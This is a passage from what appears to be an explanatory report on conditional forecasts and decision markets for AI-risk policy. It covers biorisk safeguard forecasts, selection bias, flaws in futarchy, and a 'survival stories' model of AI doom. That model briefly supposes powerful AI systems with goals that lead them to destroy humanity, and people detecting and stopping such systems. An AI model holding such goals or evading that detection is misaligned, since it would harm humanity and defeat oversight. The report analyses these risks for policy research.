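The ratings are rough because only eight raters took part, and they spent at most a minute on each question. The method is also better at finding warning signs than at choosing policies. In the example above, verified limits would cut the forecaster's estimate by 12 points, from 20% to 8%. But they have only a 6% chance of happening, so learning whether they will would change the estimate by only about 1.4 points on average. An excellent policy will therefore get a low rating if nobody expects it to happen. McCaslin and colleagues leave policies to a later stage, in which forecasters estimate how much each one would reduce the risk and what it would cost.

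### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

The institute has forecast how policies would affect the risk of people using AI to make biological weapons. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then estimated how that chance would change under 13 hypothetical levels of AI capability and with several safeguards in place.

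| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards on models were measures to stop users from tricking them into giving forbidden help, and a requirement to keep the most advanced models' weights private. The safeguard on orders was a law that would require sellers of synthetic DNA and similar material to check customers and their orders.

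According to the median estimates, the safeguards together would remove about nine-tenths of the extra risk from AI that helps non-experts make influenza. The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% would save at least 0.0085 × 100,000 = 850 lives a year in expectation. A government can compare that with the cost of the safeguards, which it can't do with the 0.3% alone. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, reports that safeguards on the most advanced models are still mostly voluntary in the United States and that DNA screening isn't mandatory across the whole private market.

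The study also showed how quickly an unconditional estimate can go out of date. Most experts thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already did so in April 2025. An expert who had said 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passed the test should presumably have moved towards 1.5%. Those two estimates were consistent only if the expert gave AI less than a 20% chance of passing in time, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%.

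But an AI that passes a written test may not be able to help a novice in a laboratory. The nonprofit Active Site tested this by randomly assigning 153 novices to work with or without mid-2025 AI models. After eight weeks, 5.2% of those with AI had completed three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters to predict these results. The median forecast was 27% with AI and 12% without. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 40% with AI and 30% without. When 65 of the forecasters learned the results, their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also gave a median estimate of 1.3% if half the novices in a future trial succeeded.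 This lets others see in advance which evidence should change the estimate, though the trial provides little evidence about today's much stronger models.

Parry and colleagues' forecasts depend on evidence rather than policies, and the expert panel's 2026 forecasts, described earlier, depend on how fast AI progresses. Nobody seems to have published comparable 2026 forecasts of AI catastrophe under different policies, such as a treaty, a pause and no new policy.

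### When a policy is a sign of danger

Even if such forecasts existed, governments could easily misread them. The probability of catastrophe given that governments adopt a policy is not the probability that would result from adopting it, because governments may adopt it only when the risk is already high.

In a hypothetical set of 100 futures, half are alarming and half are calm. Verified limits halve the risk in both kinds, but governments are much more likely to adopt them in the alarming ones.

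| Kind of future | Number | Governments adopt limits in | Risk with limits | Risk without limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 50 | 40 | 20% | 40% |
| Calm | 50 | 5 | 2% | 4% |

Governments adopt limits in 45 futures, where the average risk is (40 × 20% + 5 × 2%) / 45 = 18%. In the other 55, it is (10 × 40% + 45 × 4%) / 55 = 10.5%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would therefore say that the risk is 18% if governments adopt limits and 10.5% if they don't. Adopting limits in every future would halve the risk, from 22% with no limits in any future to 11%, but a minister might conclude from the forecast that limits are dangerous.

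The error can also go the other way. Governments that adopt limits may be more competent in general, which would make the limits look more effective than they are.

In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight imagines people forecasting the risk of nuclear war if President Trump sends American forces to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine. They would consider the danger of American and Russian forces fighting. But they would also reason that a president who had ordered the no-fly zone might be inclined to do other dangerous things, which would raise their forecast even if the no-fly zone itself were harmless.

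One remedy is to ask for the risk given both the policy and the state of the world, as in the rows of the table. The estimates then correctly show that limits halve the risk. Forecasters in the epidemic study were asked something like this when they were given a fixed level of AI capability and asked about the risk with and without safeguards. Another remedy is to tell forecasters to imagine that governments chose the policy by lottery, so that its adoption reveals nothing about the state of the world. Forecasters can answer this, but nobody can score their answers unless a government actually holds the lottery.

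### Decision markets

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed getting conditional forecasts from people who bet money on them. In a prediction market, a contract that pays $1 if an event happens might trade at 30 cents, which suggests that traders give the event about a 30% chance. A decision market applies this to a choice:

1. The organisers pick a measure of success, such as whether a war breaks out.
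2. They open a separate market on that measure for each option.
3. The decision-maker compares the prices and chooses an option.
4. The organisers cancel all bets on the other options and return the money.
5. Bets on the chosen option pay out when the result is known.

In *Conditional Markets*, Hanson uses the example of whether to move troops. If market prices show a higher chance of war when the troops move than when they stay, that is advice to leave them where they are. He calls government by such markets "futarchy".

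People sometimes infer conditional forecasts from ordinary markets. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond* (2026) looked at how the Democrats' chance of winning an election moved with the chance that their candidate, Platner, would drop out. It inferred that he was lowering their chance of winning by about 10 percentage points compared with an unknown replacement. The post acknowledges that this assumes the news affecting his chance of dropping out didn't change the party's prospects in some other way.

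Dynomight argues that decision markets have the same problem even if everyone promises to follow the prices. Suppose market prices determine which of two coins is flipped, and traders win if it lands heads. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Coin A is the better choice, but traders will pay more for B if they expect to learn which kind of coin it is before the market closes. They will win $1 if B always lands heads, and they will get their money back if it always lands tails, because A will be flipped instead.

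Someone tried this on Manifold, a play-money betting site, and the price of coin B rose to about 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. For the same reason, a risky AI policy could look better than a reliable one.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the price of coin B is misleading but thinks organisers can avoid the problem. He says it arises only when new information appears after traders set a price and someone uses that information to make the decision. He therefore recommends letting people with inside information trade, and announcing the decision time so that prices just before it reflect everything known. If the time is uncertain, he recommends opening a new market before each possible decision, with "wait" as one of the options.

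Randomising the decision can also help. If a government in the 100 futures tossed a coin to decide on limits, the forecasts would be correct, at 11% with limits and 22% without. *Decision Selection Bias*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, suggests a more limited version in which the organisers randomly reject about 5% of the changes they would otherwise have made. Hanson admits that this corrects only the forecast for not making a change, and a reader added that even this forecast would have to apply specifically to the random rejections. Governments also seem unlikely to reject an AI treaty by lottery.

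### Few traders and false answers

Conditional markets give people little reason to trade on unlikely policies. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and a trader knows it is worth 80 cents if governments adopt a treaty. If the treaty has a 6% chance, the trader's expected gain is 0.06 × 30 = 1.8 cents, or 3.6%. A savings account that pays 4% would earn more in a year. The price could therefore stay badly wrong for a long time, and ambitious policies that few people expect would have some of the least reliable prices.

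*Replication Markets* (2020) describes a similar problem in forecasting which scientific results will hold up. If forecasters can guess which studies someone will repeat, they may neglect the others. The paper proposes choosing studies at random and paying more for those less likely to be selected. A study with a 5% chance of selection would pay 20 times the usual amount, so the expected reward would stay the same. No multiplier would work for forecasts of human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the payment. The institute's tournament partly avoided this problem by rewarding people for predicting one another's forecasts, which encourages agreement but doesn't guarantee accuracy.

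People may also lie to change the decision. Suppose plan A has a 60% chance of success and the market prices it correctly, while plan B has a 55% chance but is priced at 30%. A trader who only corrects B's price gains nothing, because the organisers will still choose A, which is already priced correctly, and cancel the bets on B. If the trader also pushes A down to 50%, the organisers choose B. The trader then profits from having corrected B's price and loses nothing on the false report about A, because those bets are cancelled. *Carroll Mechanisms* cites a proof by Othman and Sandholm that some decision markets reward traders for causing a worse choice.

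*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that occasionally choosing at random can restore the incentive to forecast honestly, provided that every option has some chance of being chosen. An AI company might still accept a loss in the market to make a pause look dangerous, since a pause could cost it far more.

### Starting from survival

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, get conditional estimates in a different way. They begin with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives only if one of the premises is false, so they ask what could make it false. They consider four possibilities:

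- Technical barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough.
- People ban the research that would make it so powerful.
- Powerful AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity.
- People can reliably detect and stop the systems that have dangerous goals.

The probability of destruction, or p(doom), is the chance that all four ways humanity could survive fail. Suppose each has a 20% chance of working if the ones before it have failed. P(doom) is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. If campaigners raised the chance of a ban from 20% to 60%, it would fall to 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 20%. Someone who gives a low p(doom) has to say which of the four they expect to work, while a high estimate requires considering all of them.

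Dung objects in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* that the method overestimates the risk if its list of ways to survive is incomplete. For example, many powerful AI systems might coexist in a way that doesn't fit any of the four stories.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh points to an error in the opposite direction. The method assumes that humanity is safe once one of the stories comes true. But even if a technical barrier kept AI from becoming extremely powerful, AI could still weaken political, economic and military systems until a shock brought them down together, much as banks gradually became fragile before the financial crisis.

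This also matters for the hope that an accident will frighten people into a ban, which Cappelen and colleagues consider more likely than a ban based on careful thought. Vredenburgh replies that slowly weakening systems may give no such warning until it is too late. She adds that a regulator who allows an accident in order to get a ban uses the accident's victims as a means to an end.

Vredenburgh also raises a problem with forecasting each choice separately. Suppose a precautionary rule forbids any act with more than a 1% chance of catastrophe, and each new AI system adds a 0.3% chance. The rule allows every system, but after 50 of them the total risk is 1 − 0.997⁵⁰, or about 14%. Restraint can therefore look pointless in a forecast for one release, even though a forecast for a policy covering all 50 would show what it could achieve. Forecasters have to decide whether to ask about single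 releases or whole policies, and that decision can matter as much as the accuracy of their forecasts.

### Do decision-makers use them?

There seems to be no direct evidence that leaders act differently when they receive a forecast for each option instead of a single probability. They plausibly would, since some of the health experiments suggest that warnings work better when people also learn that a remedy works. But a conditional forecast could also discourage people if it shows only a small benefit, such as the 2-point benefit from one developer stopping.

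The closest experiments concern whether managers trust markets at all. In one by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, managers underused the information in market prices when some traders were trying to manipulate those prices. Managers who only suspected manipulation also made worse decisions, even when there was none. Dianat and Siemroth compared two market designs meant to help a manager decide about a project, and the one that was better in theory did worse in practice.

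Some start-ups already use decision markets run by MetaDAO, which judges proposals by their expected effect on the price of a company's digital tokens, according to *Where are all the decision markets*. A token has a price every day, so traders can soon find out whether they were right. A government considering an AI treaty would have no such measure, and might never learn what would have happened without the treaty.
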